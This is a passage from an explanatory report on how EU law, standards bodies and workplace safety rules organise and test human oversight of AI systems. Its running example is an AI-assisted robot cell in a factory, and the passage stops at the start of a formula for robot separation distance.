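How oversight is organised may matter most, but it has the weakest evidence behind it. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes from the Joint Research Centre's experiment that individual overseers are not enough. It recommends clear rules on when to override, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance. These recommendations are sensible given what the professionals said in interviews, but the experiment did not test any of them.

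The studies therefore support a modest version of the reply. Some changes have improved people's judgements on specific tasks, mostly in short sessions where the researchers already knew the right answer. None of the experiments followed overseers through months of work or measured whether the changes reduced harm. Green is right that an organisation shouldn't assume its overseers are effective. But the child-welfare study counts against the stronger claim that people can't oversee these systems effectively, and it suggests that they do so better when they have information the system's output doesn't contain.

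In the example cell, then, a gauge that measures each gear before the arm fits it would probably help the worker more than a reminder to stay alert. The factory could also test the worker's oversight by putting a few wrong gears in the trays and counting how many the worker stops.

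## How do standards bodies make oversight testable?

A factory can put wrong gears in the trays, count how many the worker stops, and show an inspector the result. Article 14 doesn't specify how many gears such a test needs, or whether stopping eight out of ten is enough. EU product law usually leaves these details to technical standards, which expert committees write at the European Commission's request.

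### From a legal duty to something a company can show

In May 2023 the Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the AI Act, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. A joint committee drafts each text, the national bodies collect comments in a public enquiry and vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the result. The Commission then checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law and, if it does, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

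That citation creates a legal presumption of conformity. If a high-risk system conforms to a cited standard, the law presumes that it meets the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers, as the European Commission notes in its request to the two bodies. An authority that doubts this needs evidence that the system falls short. A provider may ignore the standard, but it must then prove in another way that people can oversee its system "effectively".

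Standards make "effective" oversight testable by breaking it into steps that leave evidence, because an inspector can't observe effectiveness directly. The inspector can then check whether the provider worked out how long an overseer has to react, chose a measure that fits that time, and kept the test results.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard for the Act to reach this stage. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of July, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. A quality management system is a set of procedures for the provider's whole organisation. Following these procedures shows that the provider has an orderly way of designing oversight, which is weaker evidence than a test of the oversight itself.

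The presumption of conformity doesn't cover the deployer's duties, because those are in Article 26. In the example cell, the provider of the scheduling software could rely on a cited standard to show that its override is well designed, but the factory could not use that standard to show that the supervisor who is supposed to press the override has enough training, time or authority.

### The draft European standard on human oversight

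The standard that would deal with Article 14 directly is the draft prEN 18229-3. Its requirements and guidance are mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market, in any sector, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a consultation page from BSI, the British standards body. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

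It was still a draft in early December, and the committee may change it in response to comments. CEN and CENELEC had wanted the main AI Act standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. To speed up the work, they asked the committee to let a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Some delay would do little harm, since Article 14 doesn't apply until December 2027.

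DIN sells the full draft but publishes its table of contents for free. This description is based on the table of contents, which shows what the draft covers but not how strict it is.

The draft's headings start with identifying risk scenarios, then move to the reaction timeframe and to selecting and documenting measures. Suppose the scheduling software gradually shortens the time between housings until the worker starts reaching past the arm to keep up. This takes days, so a supervisor who checks the schedule every morning could stop it. If the software could suddenly halve the interval, the supervisor would have only minutes to react, and a daily check would come too late. Article 14 sets no time limit for intervention, so a clause on reaction time would fill a gap.

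The next heading is "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". This may be the most important clause in the draft for fast machines, but the heading doesn't show what it would require. The clause could make the provider prove that technical safeguards control the risk without human help, in line with the principle that less oversight calls for more verification, or it could let the provider proceed after simply documenting that nobody could react in time. Further headings cover overload and conflict, and the review of who has been assigned to oversee. Overload presumably includes giving one person too many systems or alerts to watch.

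The draft then divides oversight measures into three classes:

- In *retrospective review*, a person examines what the system has already done, as when a production engineer goes through the week's cycle times on Friday.
- In *alert-triggered intervention*, the system calls for a person. The software might alert the supervisor whenever it plans a pace above a limit agreed with the workers.
- In *continuous monitoring*, a person watches the system as it runs.

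Each class of oversight has a different weakness. Retrospective review happens too late to stop the outputs being reviewed. Alerts work only if the system detects its own problem and false alarms are rare enough that people still believe the real ones. Continuous monitoring requires attention that people find hard to sustain. A provider that has worked out the reaction timeframe can at least rule out any class that is too slow.

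The provider may leave some measures to the deployer. The draft has clauses on when this is allowed and on "Limitations on residual risk". If those limitations are firm, they would stop a provider from selling a hazardous system and relying on instructions that the customer watch it carefully.

Two clauses in the draft cover automation bias, one on awareness and one on testing. The testing clause appears to go further than Article 14, under which the provider only has to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias. But the two clauses together take up less than one of the draft's 29 pages, which leaves little room for a detailed test method.

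### Four ways to intervene

The draft separates four functions that people tend to lump together as "the override": disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. The terms come from Article 14, and in the scheduling software each might need its own test. A supervisor disregards a proposed schedule by keeping yesterday's. To override it, the supervisor enters a later arrival time for the next housing, which the software must apply. Reversing means withdrawing a schedule that the software has already sent to the cell, though the worker may already have spent a morning rushing to meet it. In a safe state, new housings might stop arriving while the arm continues to support the one it holds, because letting go could drop it on the worker's hand.

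A system could pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, software with a working stop button may have no way to undo an instruction, and a tester would find this out only by trying to undo one.

Article 14's rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match is the easiest to test. The draft has headings for "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs" and for mechanisms to keep the reviewers independent. A tester could submit a match with only one confirmation and see whether the software blocks it, or check whether the second reviewer can see the first one's answer. The material on this rule takes up more than two pages, several times the length of the material on automation bias. A precise requirement is far easier to write for software that blocks an action than for a person's state of mind.

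### A test without a pass mark

Even a detailed test needs a threshold, and the committee's draft on risk management leaves that to providers. It requires them to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable "but does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Providers must take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account. The draft also has clauses on test plans, testing under real-world conditions and reporting.

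Suppose the scheduling software's provider decides that supervisors must catch 70% of dangerous schedules, then tests supervisors and finds that they catch 75%. If the provider chose its target by a proper process, it might conform to the standard even though supervisors miss a quarter of the dangerous schedules. A competitor could set its target at 95% for the same hazard. The committee lets providers set their own targets because one figure couldn't suit both exam scoring and surgery. As a result, conformity shows mainly that a provider has met its own target.

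### International standards and the Spanish guide

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, have also drafted ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). It gives organisations of every type guidance on "human control and monitoring of AI systems" throughout the systems' life cycle. Because it is guidance, it sets no requirements that a company could fail.

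The draft, ISO/IEC 42105, extends ISO/IEC TS 8200, an earlier document on the controllability of automated AI systems. A system is controllable if a person or another external agent can intervene in how it functions. That agent may be a machine, so a controllable system doesn't necessarily have a human overseer. In the example cell, the safety function controls the arm in this sense whenever it slows the arm down. Oversight also requires a person who knows when to intervene, and the draft adds this element.

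| Document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 | Presumption of conformity under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published, cited in October 2026 | Yes, for what it covers |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft, German enquiry closed | Only after publication and citation |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft of May 2026 | Only after publication and citation |
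| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight | Draft, ballot began in November 2025 | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Controllability | Published in 2024 | No |
| AESIA's guide | Applying Article 14 | Published, not binding | No |

The guide from Spain's AI agency, AESIA, is the most practical of the texts now publicly available, but it is already out of date in one respect. AESIA refers readers to Part 1 of the European series for the coming rules on oversight. The committee has since split up the subjects, and Part 1 now covers only logging, as CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows.

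AESIA also seems stricter than the European draft. For high-risk systems, it usually recommends that a person validate every action, even when there are many. It advises against relying on intervention afterwards, because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. None of the draft's three general classes of measure consists of prior approval. A provider that follows the draft may therefore involve people less than AESIA recommends, though Article 14 permits this outside biometric identification.

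### Deliberate errors

AESIA's most useful idea for testing is a "forced error" mode, which makes the system produce some wrong outputs to test whether people notice. In the guide's insulin pump example, the doctor has to spot an unsuitable dose, mark it as wrong and enter the right one. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before the system goes live and later to train staff.

AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, since in normal operation a deliberate error that nobody caught would become a real one. Similarly, a wrong gear that the worker misses in the gear test could end up in a customer's gearbox, so the factory should run the test on housings that it will take apart afterwards.

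This safeguard makes the results less realistic. People who know they are in a test expect mistakes and look for them. Testers are also likely to include far more errors than occur in normal work. In Kokje and colleagues' face-matching experiment, people became less inclined to report mismatches when mismatches were rare. A doctor who catches nine out of ten wrong doses in a test may catch fewer when only one dose in a thousand is wrong.

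AESIA lists 32 items of documentation that could help show compliance. They include a manual describing the forced error mode, but no record of how many errors people caught. AESIA says elsewhere that companies should evaluate whether training has worked, but a company could assemble everything on the list without showing that any overseer had passed a test.

### Checklists and tests with real overseers

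*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of possible methods, from an auditor working through a checklist to researchers watching real overseers at work and measuring what they catch. It is a position paper, so it compares the methods by argument rather than experiment.

The paper's sample checklist covers whether someone has made the overseer aware of the tendency to overtrust AI, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. A checklist like this shows whether certain arrangements exist. It is cheap, an auditor can apply it to many companies in the same way, and it reliably finds some failures, such as the lack of a stop function that the overseer may need.

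Oversight can also pass a checklist when it exists in name only. A supervisor who has sat through a presentation on automation bias, holds a training certificate and has a button within reach would meet all three requirements, even if they watch 40 cells at once and have never noticed a fault. Adding items helps only up to a point. Langer and colleagues suggest that a list could also cover the skills an overseer needs or the longest time anyone should spend on the task, but they see no natural end to such additions.

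In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and correct the outputs accurately. Researchers can also compare designs, for instance by giving two groups different explanations of the same output. Such a test comes much closer to measuring what the law is meant to achieve. Because an overseer who stopped the system on every cycle would catch every fault, the test also has to count unnecessary interventions.

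Langer and colleagues point out that to test oversight, companies would need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and often several studies before they could draw a reliable conclusion. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat the test, since a software update or a change of staff can invalidate old results.

Measuring an overseer's detection rate precisely takes many faults. If an overseer catches 8 of 10 inserted faults, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate is 44% to 97%. Catching 80 of 100 narrows the range to between 71% and 87%. But if one work cycle in a thousand is faulty and each cycle takes a minute, 100 faults would take about 208 eight-hour shifts to occur on their own. No company will wait that long, so testers have to insert extra faults, and the test then differs from the overseer's real job, where faults are rarer.

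Empirical tests can mislead in other ways. A one-hour session with rested volunteers is weak evidence of how well people will oversee a system in the seventh hour of a night shift. Results from one workplace may not carry over to another, because oversight depends on context. Unfair outputs are especially hard to score because, as Langer and colleagues note, no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once.

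The proposed compromise is to start with a checklist and add an empirical test when the results aren't clear enough. This would save money, but the checklist gives a clear, wrong result for the supervisor with 40 cells, so no test would follow. It would be better to decide when to test by how much depends on the overseer. If the provider's risk assessment relies on a person to prevent serious harm, the provider should have to show that people in that position can do so. A checklist may be enough when the person is only one of several safeguards against minor errors.

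An imperfect standard would be better than none. Langer and colleagues warn that without a standard, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that it chose the best option available. A careful small business without a compliance department might also give up on a useful system because it couldn't tell whether its oversight was lawful.

### Should committees settle these questions?

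Legislators don't have the time or expertise to specify how to test an override function, so standards committees do this work. Companies have practical reasons to want this. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing, for *European AI Standards* (2025), which describes harmonised standards as the cornerstone of efficient compliance. The consumer organisation ANEC, which helped write EN 18286, also welcomed that standard for turning legal requirements into processes that others can verify, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

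The objection is that some of the questions aren't technical. When opening an inquiry in September 2025, the European Ombudsman observed that the two private bodies would have to make broad, discretionary choices about how to protect fundamental rights. One such choice is how many unfair rejections a hiring tool's overseer may miss. Experts can measure how many the overseer misses, but they can't derive the right limit from their expertise.

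The Commission is supposed to keep these choices under public control. The European Ombudsman reminded it that it must monitor the standards bodies' work in detail and verify each standard before citing it. In January 2025, before the inquiry began, the complainant's representatives met the Commission to ask about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the diversity of the committee's experts, according to a document the Ombudsman published. These questions matter because a finished standard doesn't show whose interests shaped it.

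The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. She still asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her finding doesn't resolve the objection that private committees are deciding matters of public policy.

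Some groups also lack the people to take part fully. Voting goes through 34 national bodies, and the European Trade Union Confederation told a CEN-CENELEC (2026) event in January that it doesn't have enough experts to send one to each. It called its right to give an opinion on drafts "nice to have" but with "limited teeth", and has seldom used it. The unions' limited say is a particular problem for the clause on overload, because how many cells one supervisor should watch, and for how long, is a question about working conditions, which unions and employers normally negotiate.

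A committee can reasonably decide how to run a test, such as how many faults to insert, how long a session should last and what to record. But someone answerable to the people at risk needs to decide how many missed faults are acceptable. Under the draft risk management standard, the company that sells the system would set that number first, rather than the committee or a public body, and an authority would have to challenge it afterwards.

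## Which law covers an AI-driven robot in a factory?

Three bodies of EU law apply to the example cell. Machinery law covers the arm and any AI that keeps people safe from it, the AI Act covers software that manages the worker, and workplace safety law covers the employer. Until July 2026, the AI Act was also due to apply directly to AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

### What changed in July 2026

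Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. For products under Section A, such as medical devices, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply directly, including Article 14 on human oversight. For products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, those requirements apply only through the product laws themselves. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July, moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

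Very little of the AI Act still applies to a high-risk safety system in a machine. Article 2(2) keeps the test for whether the system is high-risk, an option for member states to allow trials in real-world conditions, and a group of closing articles that mostly amend other laws. The provider's duty to design for human oversight and the deployer's duty to assign competent people to that oversight no longer apply directly. Read literally, Article 2(2) also removes the duty to support AI literacy for these systems, although that duty still covers lower-risk AI.

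The Commission must adopt delegated acts that add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. The acts must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, including Article 14 on human oversight, as well as its articles on quality management, log-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must also ensure "a level of protection consistent with" the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within two months, or four if either asks for more time.

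The Commission did not appear to have published a draft by early December 2026. Its expert group on machinery, which helps it prepare such acts, was still discussing a guide to the Machinery Regulation in April, according to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). One of the guide's five drafting subgroups deals with AI, but the guide will not be binding.

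EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that the effect of the change will depend on what the delegated acts contain. The Commission could copy Article 14 almost word for word or adapt it heavily to machines. It would struggle to defend a version that required only a stop button and a warning in the manual, because the level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act.

In the meantime, manufacturers may use the AI Act's harmonised standards to gain a presumption of conformity with the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. This is of little use yet, because the standard on human oversight is still a draft and the Machinery Regulation's Annex III does not yet contain most of the requirements that such standards would cover.

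### What the Machinery Regulation already requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. The directive had gaps in its coverage of new digital technologies, according to a 2020 Commission report cited in the regulation's recitals. For about eighteen months after the regulation takes effect, manufacturers will have to meet its rules on learning machines but not the AI Act's requirements.

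Article 14 of the AI Act relies on a person who watches the system and steps in, while the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to limit the need for operators to intervene. Manufacturers must first eliminate hazards through design, then protect people from those that remain, and only then warn users about what is left. Under the regulation, an emergency stop is "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them", so the integrator of the example cell can't justify a dangerous arm by pointing to an alert worker with a stop button. The regulation doesn't require an emergency stop if pressing it would not reduce the risk, for instance because it would not make the arm stop any sooner.

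Several rules in Annex III still affect how well a person can oversee a machine. Manufacturers must reduce operators' fatigue and stress to the minimum possible, and one principle they have to consider is "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". This is sensible because people's attention declines quickly on a long watch. The principle counts against a cell in which the worker has to study the vision system's choices on a screen all day.

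Another principle concerns machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that can work with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, such a machine must respond appropriately to people, including to their words and gestures. It must also communicate "what it is going to do and why" in a way operators can understand. In the example cell, a lamp over the tray that the arm is about to reach for could show the worker what the arm will do. The reason is harder to convey when the arm changes course because software has predicted a hand movement. Explaining every change of path on a screen could break another rule, which prohibits overloading the operator with information.

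Annex III also has rules for the control systems of self-evolving machines:

- The control system must not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space".
- It must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for one year.
- It must be possible "at all times to correct the machinery" so that it stays inherently safe.

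The third rule is the closest to the override in Article 14, but it doesn't specify who must be able to make the correction or how quickly. An engineer who can reset the arm after a shift might satisfy it.

For every machine, the regulation prohibits changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, whether an operator or the machine makes them, including during a learning phase. A safety system may therefore keep learning in the factory only if what it learns can't make the robot cell dangerous. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover hazards that could arise later from the ways the machine is designed to change. If a vision system is designed to adapt to a worker's reach, for example, the manufacturer has to consider how the system and the worker might interact after a month.

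Manufacturers must design moving parts so that they don't cause dangerous contact. Where a risk persists, they must fit guards, which are physical barriers, or protective devices such as sensors. Protective devices must ensure that people cannot "reach moving parts while the parts are moving". This rule is hard to meet with an arm that slows down near a worker but doesn't stop, so the integrator would probably have to show that contact with the slowed arm could not cause an accident in the first place.

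At the April meeting, France raised a similar problem with the draft revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard on assessing machine risks. The draft would allow alternatives to physical guards where these are impractical, which appears to conflict with the regulation. Some participants argued that guards should not be the only lawful solution, but the group broadly agreed that the draft needed to align better with the law.

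### A supervisor for machines that drive themselves

The Machinery Regulation gives a person an explicit supervisory role only over autonomous mobile machinery. For example, a self-driving cart that brings the gearbox housings to the bench must, where relevant, have a supervisory function that lets a supervisor monitor it remotely. The supervisor must get a "complete and accurate view" of the cart's operation, movement and safe positioning, and alerts about present or impending dangers that require them to intervene. The cart must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

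The supervisor can only stop the cart, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These commands are allowed to work only if the supervisor can see the cart and its working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. The cart must perform its safety functions by itself while the supervisor is giving commands, so a remote start command shouldn't disable the sensor that detects a person in the way. Depending on the risk assessment, the cart must travel inside a protected zone, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both.

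These rules put the supervisor on the loop, with much narrower powers than an overseer has under Article 14, but they specify more precisely what the supervisor must see and may do. They set no standard for the supervisor's training and no limit on how many carts one person may watch. They also don't cover an arm fixed to a bench, even though the worker spends far more time within reach of the arm than of the cart.

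### When an outside body has to check the machine

An AI system in a machine is high-risk under the AI Act if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a safety component of the machine or itself be a product that machinery law covers. Second, that machine or product must be one that needs a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for this work.

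Manufacturers of most machines, including ordinary robot cells, carry out the assessment themselves. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the exceptions in two parts. Products in Part A always need a notified body. They include safety components that use machine learning to protect people and have "fully or partially self-evolving" behaviour. Part A also includes machines with such a system built in, but the notified body needs to assess only that system.

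Part B includes devices that detect people, such as the laser scanners that many factories install around robots. Manufacturers may assess these devices themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, they must involve a notified body. Many products could need a notified body at first. In April, the European Commission and the standards bodies were still checking about 670 existing machinery standards against the new regulation, and participants were concerned that these standards covered AI only partly.

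Part A is hard to apply because the term "self-evolving" is ambiguous. It clearly covers a detector that keeps learning in the factory, but it may not cover one that learned from images before sale and has not changed since. "Evolving" suggests continuing change, which favours the narrower reading. The purpose of the rule favours the wider one, because a detector with fixed software can still have learned to look for blue gloves instead of hands, and an outside check before sale might reveal that.

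Industry groups representing makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden machinery and materials-handling equipment raised this uncertainty with the Commission, according to *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, an article by IBF Solutions, which sells machine safety software. They argued that manufacturers could not confidently choose a safety architecture or design their software without knowing what the term meant.

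### Classifying three parts of the example cell

The July amendment also changed the AI Act's definition of "safety component". A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, convenience, performance optimisation or quality control does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

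The vision system in the example cell chooses parts, which is automation. Picking the wrong gear would produce a faulty gearbox but injure no one, and the separate safety function slows the arm near the worker whatever the vision system chooses. A bad grip is more serious because the arm could drop a heavy shaft on the worker's hand, and a sensor that only measures distance would not prevent that. The vision system might then count as a safety component because its failure is dangerous. It would probably still not be high-risk, since choosing parts is not a protective measure and so would not bring the cell into Part A. The integrator's duty to prevent the accident would instead come from the Machinery Regulation's general rule that a machine must not drop a part it is holding.

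The same vision system predicts where the worker's hands will go. Its provider could sell this feature as performance optimisation, because the arm would slow down less often, or as a safety function that protects the worker. Under the European Parliament and Council's recitals, the provider determines the intended purpose, so it has some influence over the classification. But if the worker's safety depended on the predictions, their failure would be dangerous, and calling the feature an efficiency feature would not exclude it from the definition.

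The integrator might replace the distance sensor with a camera system that has learned to recognise people and slows the arm when it detects someone. This system is a safety component because its whole purpose is to protect people. If it is self-evolving, it belongs in Part A and is high-risk. In that case, a notified body has to assess it from January 2027, and the requirements carried over from the AI Act will apply by August 2028.

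If "self-evolving" excludes fixed software, whether the detector is high-risk could depend on who makes it. A vendor that sells it separately is selling a device that detects people, which is in Part B. The recitals suggest that a product can still contain high-risk AI when its manufacturer can choose self-assessment, although they discuss this for products in Section A. An integrator that develops the same detector for its own cell is selling a robot cell, which is in neither part. Nobody outside the company would have to check the detector, so it would not be high-risk and the delegated acts would not cover it. The worker would face the same danger either way, which is a good reason for the Commission to adopt the wider reading in its guide.

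The scheduling software can be high-risk for a different reason. Point 4 of Annex III to the AI Act covers AI in employment, including systems intended "to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics" and systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. Software that learns how fast each worker is and assigns work accordingly falls under the first category, and software that scores workers on their errors falls under the second. Software that times the next housing by counting stock falls under neither. A provider can sometimes claim an exemption because its system poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people, as one that scores workers would.

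This software is high-risk whether or not a notified body is involved. Moving machinery to Section B doesn't affect it either, because Article 2(2) applies only to systems that are high-risk as products or safety components.

| Part of the cell | Safety component? | High-risk under the AI Act? | Main source of oversight rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned part-picking, with a separate safety function | Usually not | Probably not | Machinery Regulation |
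| Learned person detector that slows the arm | Yes | Yes if self-evolving, otherwise uncertain | Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements to be added by August 2028 |
| Software that allocates tasks by individual behaviour or scores workers | Not normally | Yes | Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, from December 2027 |

From December 2027, the AI Act will therefore require the factory to assign a competent overseer to the software that scores the worker, but not to the detector that protects the worker's hands.

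### The deployer's duties are not on the list

The Commission does not have to carry over Article 26, which contains the deployer's duties. The factory will not have to give anyone the training, authority and support to oversee the detector unless some other law requires it.

The Commission probably can't fix this in the delegated acts. It can only add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which covers the design and construction of products and binds manufacturers, not the factories that use the machines. Article 13 of the AI Act is among the provisions to be carried over, so the manufacturer may have to describe the oversight measures that the detector needs, but nothing in the product rules would oblige the factory to carry them out.

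A factory takes on a manufacturer's duties if it makes a substantial modification, which is a change that the manufacturer did not plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires significant new protective measures. For example, the factory might retrain the detector on its own images and find that the arm now needs an extra guard and changes to its safety controls. It would then have to assess the modified machine's conformity and take responsibility for it. A factory that uses the detector as delivered does not have these duties.

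### What employers must do instead

The Machinery Regulation leaves the protection of workers using machines to member states, whose rules must meet the minimum standards in the EU's workplace safety directives. The Framework Directive of 1989 (89/391/EEC) requires employers to ensure workers' safety and health in every aspect related to the work. Employers must assess the risks, combat them at source and adapt the work to the individual, especially when it is monotonous or done at a predetermined rate. The Work Equipment Directive of 2009 (2009/104/EC) also requires equipment to be suitable for the job and remain safe throughout its use. If safety depends on how a machine is installed, a competent person must inspect it before its first use.

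Some of these duties closely match Article 26. Employers must train workers when they introduce new equipment or technology, and must consider each worker's capabilities when assigning tasks. They must also consult workers or their representatives about how new technology will affect safety and health. A worker who leaves their workstation because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger must not be put at a disadvantage for doing so.

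That last protection is narrower than the authority an overseer needs. Suppose the detector misses dark gloves about once a week, but the arm has not yet hit anyone. The worker may not be in immediate danger, but someone should have the authority to take the detector out of use until the supplier fixes it. The directives require the employer to deal with the risk. Unlike Article 26, they don't expressly require the employer to tell the supplier, which could warn other factories.

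Record-keeping is another gap, because the deployer's duty to keep logs under Article 26 will not apply to the detector. The European Union's machinery rules require data on the detector's safety decisions to be available for a year, but "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when an authority asks. This rule does not give a safety representative investigating a near miss any right to the data.

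In other respects the directives are stronger than Article 26. They apply now, to every machine, whether or not it contains AI, and an employer can't satisfy them just by appointing an overseer. For a collision that happens too fast for anyone to react, the employer's duty to combat risks at source is more useful than a duty to have someone watching. Losing Article 26 matters more for problems that develop slowly, such as a detector that becomes less accurate after the factory changes its lighting or its workers' gloves. A careful employer would include these problems in the risk assessment, but others might not think of them, and the directives don't mention AI systems whose performance declines.

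### Unions and industry disagree about the change

Trade unions see the move as a loss of protection. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written by two officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, describes an imaginary forklift with AI-controlled emergency braking. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system doesn't recognise them as a person, and the brakes never engage. The driver gets no explanation, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Ståhl and Romani want responsibility to stay with those who design, manufacture and deploy the technology, not with workers.

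They also object that the change leaves safeguards unsettled for two years. Moving machinery to Section B did not cause all of this delay, because the same amendment postponed the high-risk rules for medical devices and other products to August 2028. The move does create a new risk, because the AI Act's rules for medical devices will start on that date automatically, whereas the corresponding rules for machines will exist only if the Commission has adopted them by then.

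Ståhl and Romani rightly argue that standards can't make up for missing legislation. For now, a manufacturer may follow the AI Act's standards, but it can legally ignore them if it meets the Machinery Regulation in another way. Ståhl and Romani also fear that narrowing the definition of "safety component" any further could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking. The definition adopted in July appears to include such braking, since the braking is meant to prevent injuries and its failure would endanger people. Whether a notified body has to check it still depends on the meaning of "self-evolving".

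The argument for the change is that manufacturers shouldn't have to follow two overlapping laws for one machine. About 98% of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized, according to the European Union's recitals, and few are likely to have specialists in both laws. According to EUROGIP, a manufacturer should no longer need separate conformity assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. It says the legislators aim to reorganise the obligations, not eliminate them.

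The saving may be smaller than this suggests. For products that remain in Section A, the AI Act already makes its requirements part of the assessment under the product law, so manufacturers don't go through two separate procedures. Machine builders mainly gain a single set of requirements written for machines. That could also improve safety, because a requirement for a robot arm can be more specific than Article 14, which also has to suit medical devices and exam software.

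The four industry groups had earlier asked the Commission to postpone the Machinery Regulation's third-party checks on self-evolving safety systems until at least 24 months after it finished its guidance. In November 2025 the European Trade Union Confederation replied that a delay would create more uncertainty and more machines that broke the rules. It considered assessment by a notified body crucial for AI with a safety function. By March 2026, according to IBF Solutions, the industry groups had dropped the request without giving a reason and were asking only for a delay to the cybersecurity rules. The checks on self-evolving systems are therefore still due to begin in January 2027.

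### The United States regulates the employer

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, has no standard for robots. It relies on general rules, such as those on guarding machines and cutting off their power during maintenance. It also relies on the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

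R15.06, the American robot safety standard, is voluntary but has some legal weight, because OSHA can use it as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard and knows of a feasible way to reduce it. That is harder to show for a new kind of failure, such as a detector that misses dark gloves, than for an unguarded blade.

The general duty clause binds the employer, not the robot's manufacturer, whose main legal risk is a lawsuit after an accident. The clause doesn't require anyone to oversee an AI system, and no federal rule requires an outside body to assess a learned person detector before a factory uses it. An integrator in Europe could also avoid such an assessment if "self-evolving" turns out to exclude software that no longer learns.

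## What stops a collaborative robot before it injures someone?

A person detector protects people only if the arm then slows or stops in time. The detailed rules for this are in ISO 10218. Its 2025 edition includes most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification on collaborative robots. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) that the 2011 edition only listed the methods of collaboration, so integrators had to combine it with the 2016 specification.

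In the EU, manufacturers that follow the new edition have had a presumption of conformity since 7 September 2026, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026). The decision repeals the whole list of machinery standards from 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces the old directive, so the Commission will have to cite the standard again under the new law for the presumption to continue.

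### Four ways to share a space

EU-OSHA describes four methods, which an integrator can combine:

- In *monitored standstill*, the arm stops when a person enters the shared space, and the control system checks that it stays still. The motors keep their power, so the arm can resume when the person leaves.
- In *hand-guided control*, the person steers the arm with a device such as a joystick, and the arm stops when they let go.
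- In *speed and separation monitoring*, both move at once, but the control system keeps them far enough apart for the arm to stop before it reaches the person.
- In *power and force limiting*, the arm may touch the person, but the contact must stay below limits for force and pressure.

ISO (2025) gives the last three their own clauses on collaborative applications and lists monitored standstill among the general safety functions.

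The example cell could use several of these. The arm could stand still while it holds a housing for the worker to bolt, and it could slow down as the worker gets closer when it is carrying gears across the bench. Standing still protects hands best, but if the arm stopped every time the worker reached in, it would stop many times an hour.

### How far apart is far enough?

Speed and separation monitoring depends on a minimum distance. *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019), an article on a company blog, gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066. With its two terms for measurement error combined into one, Z, the formula is:

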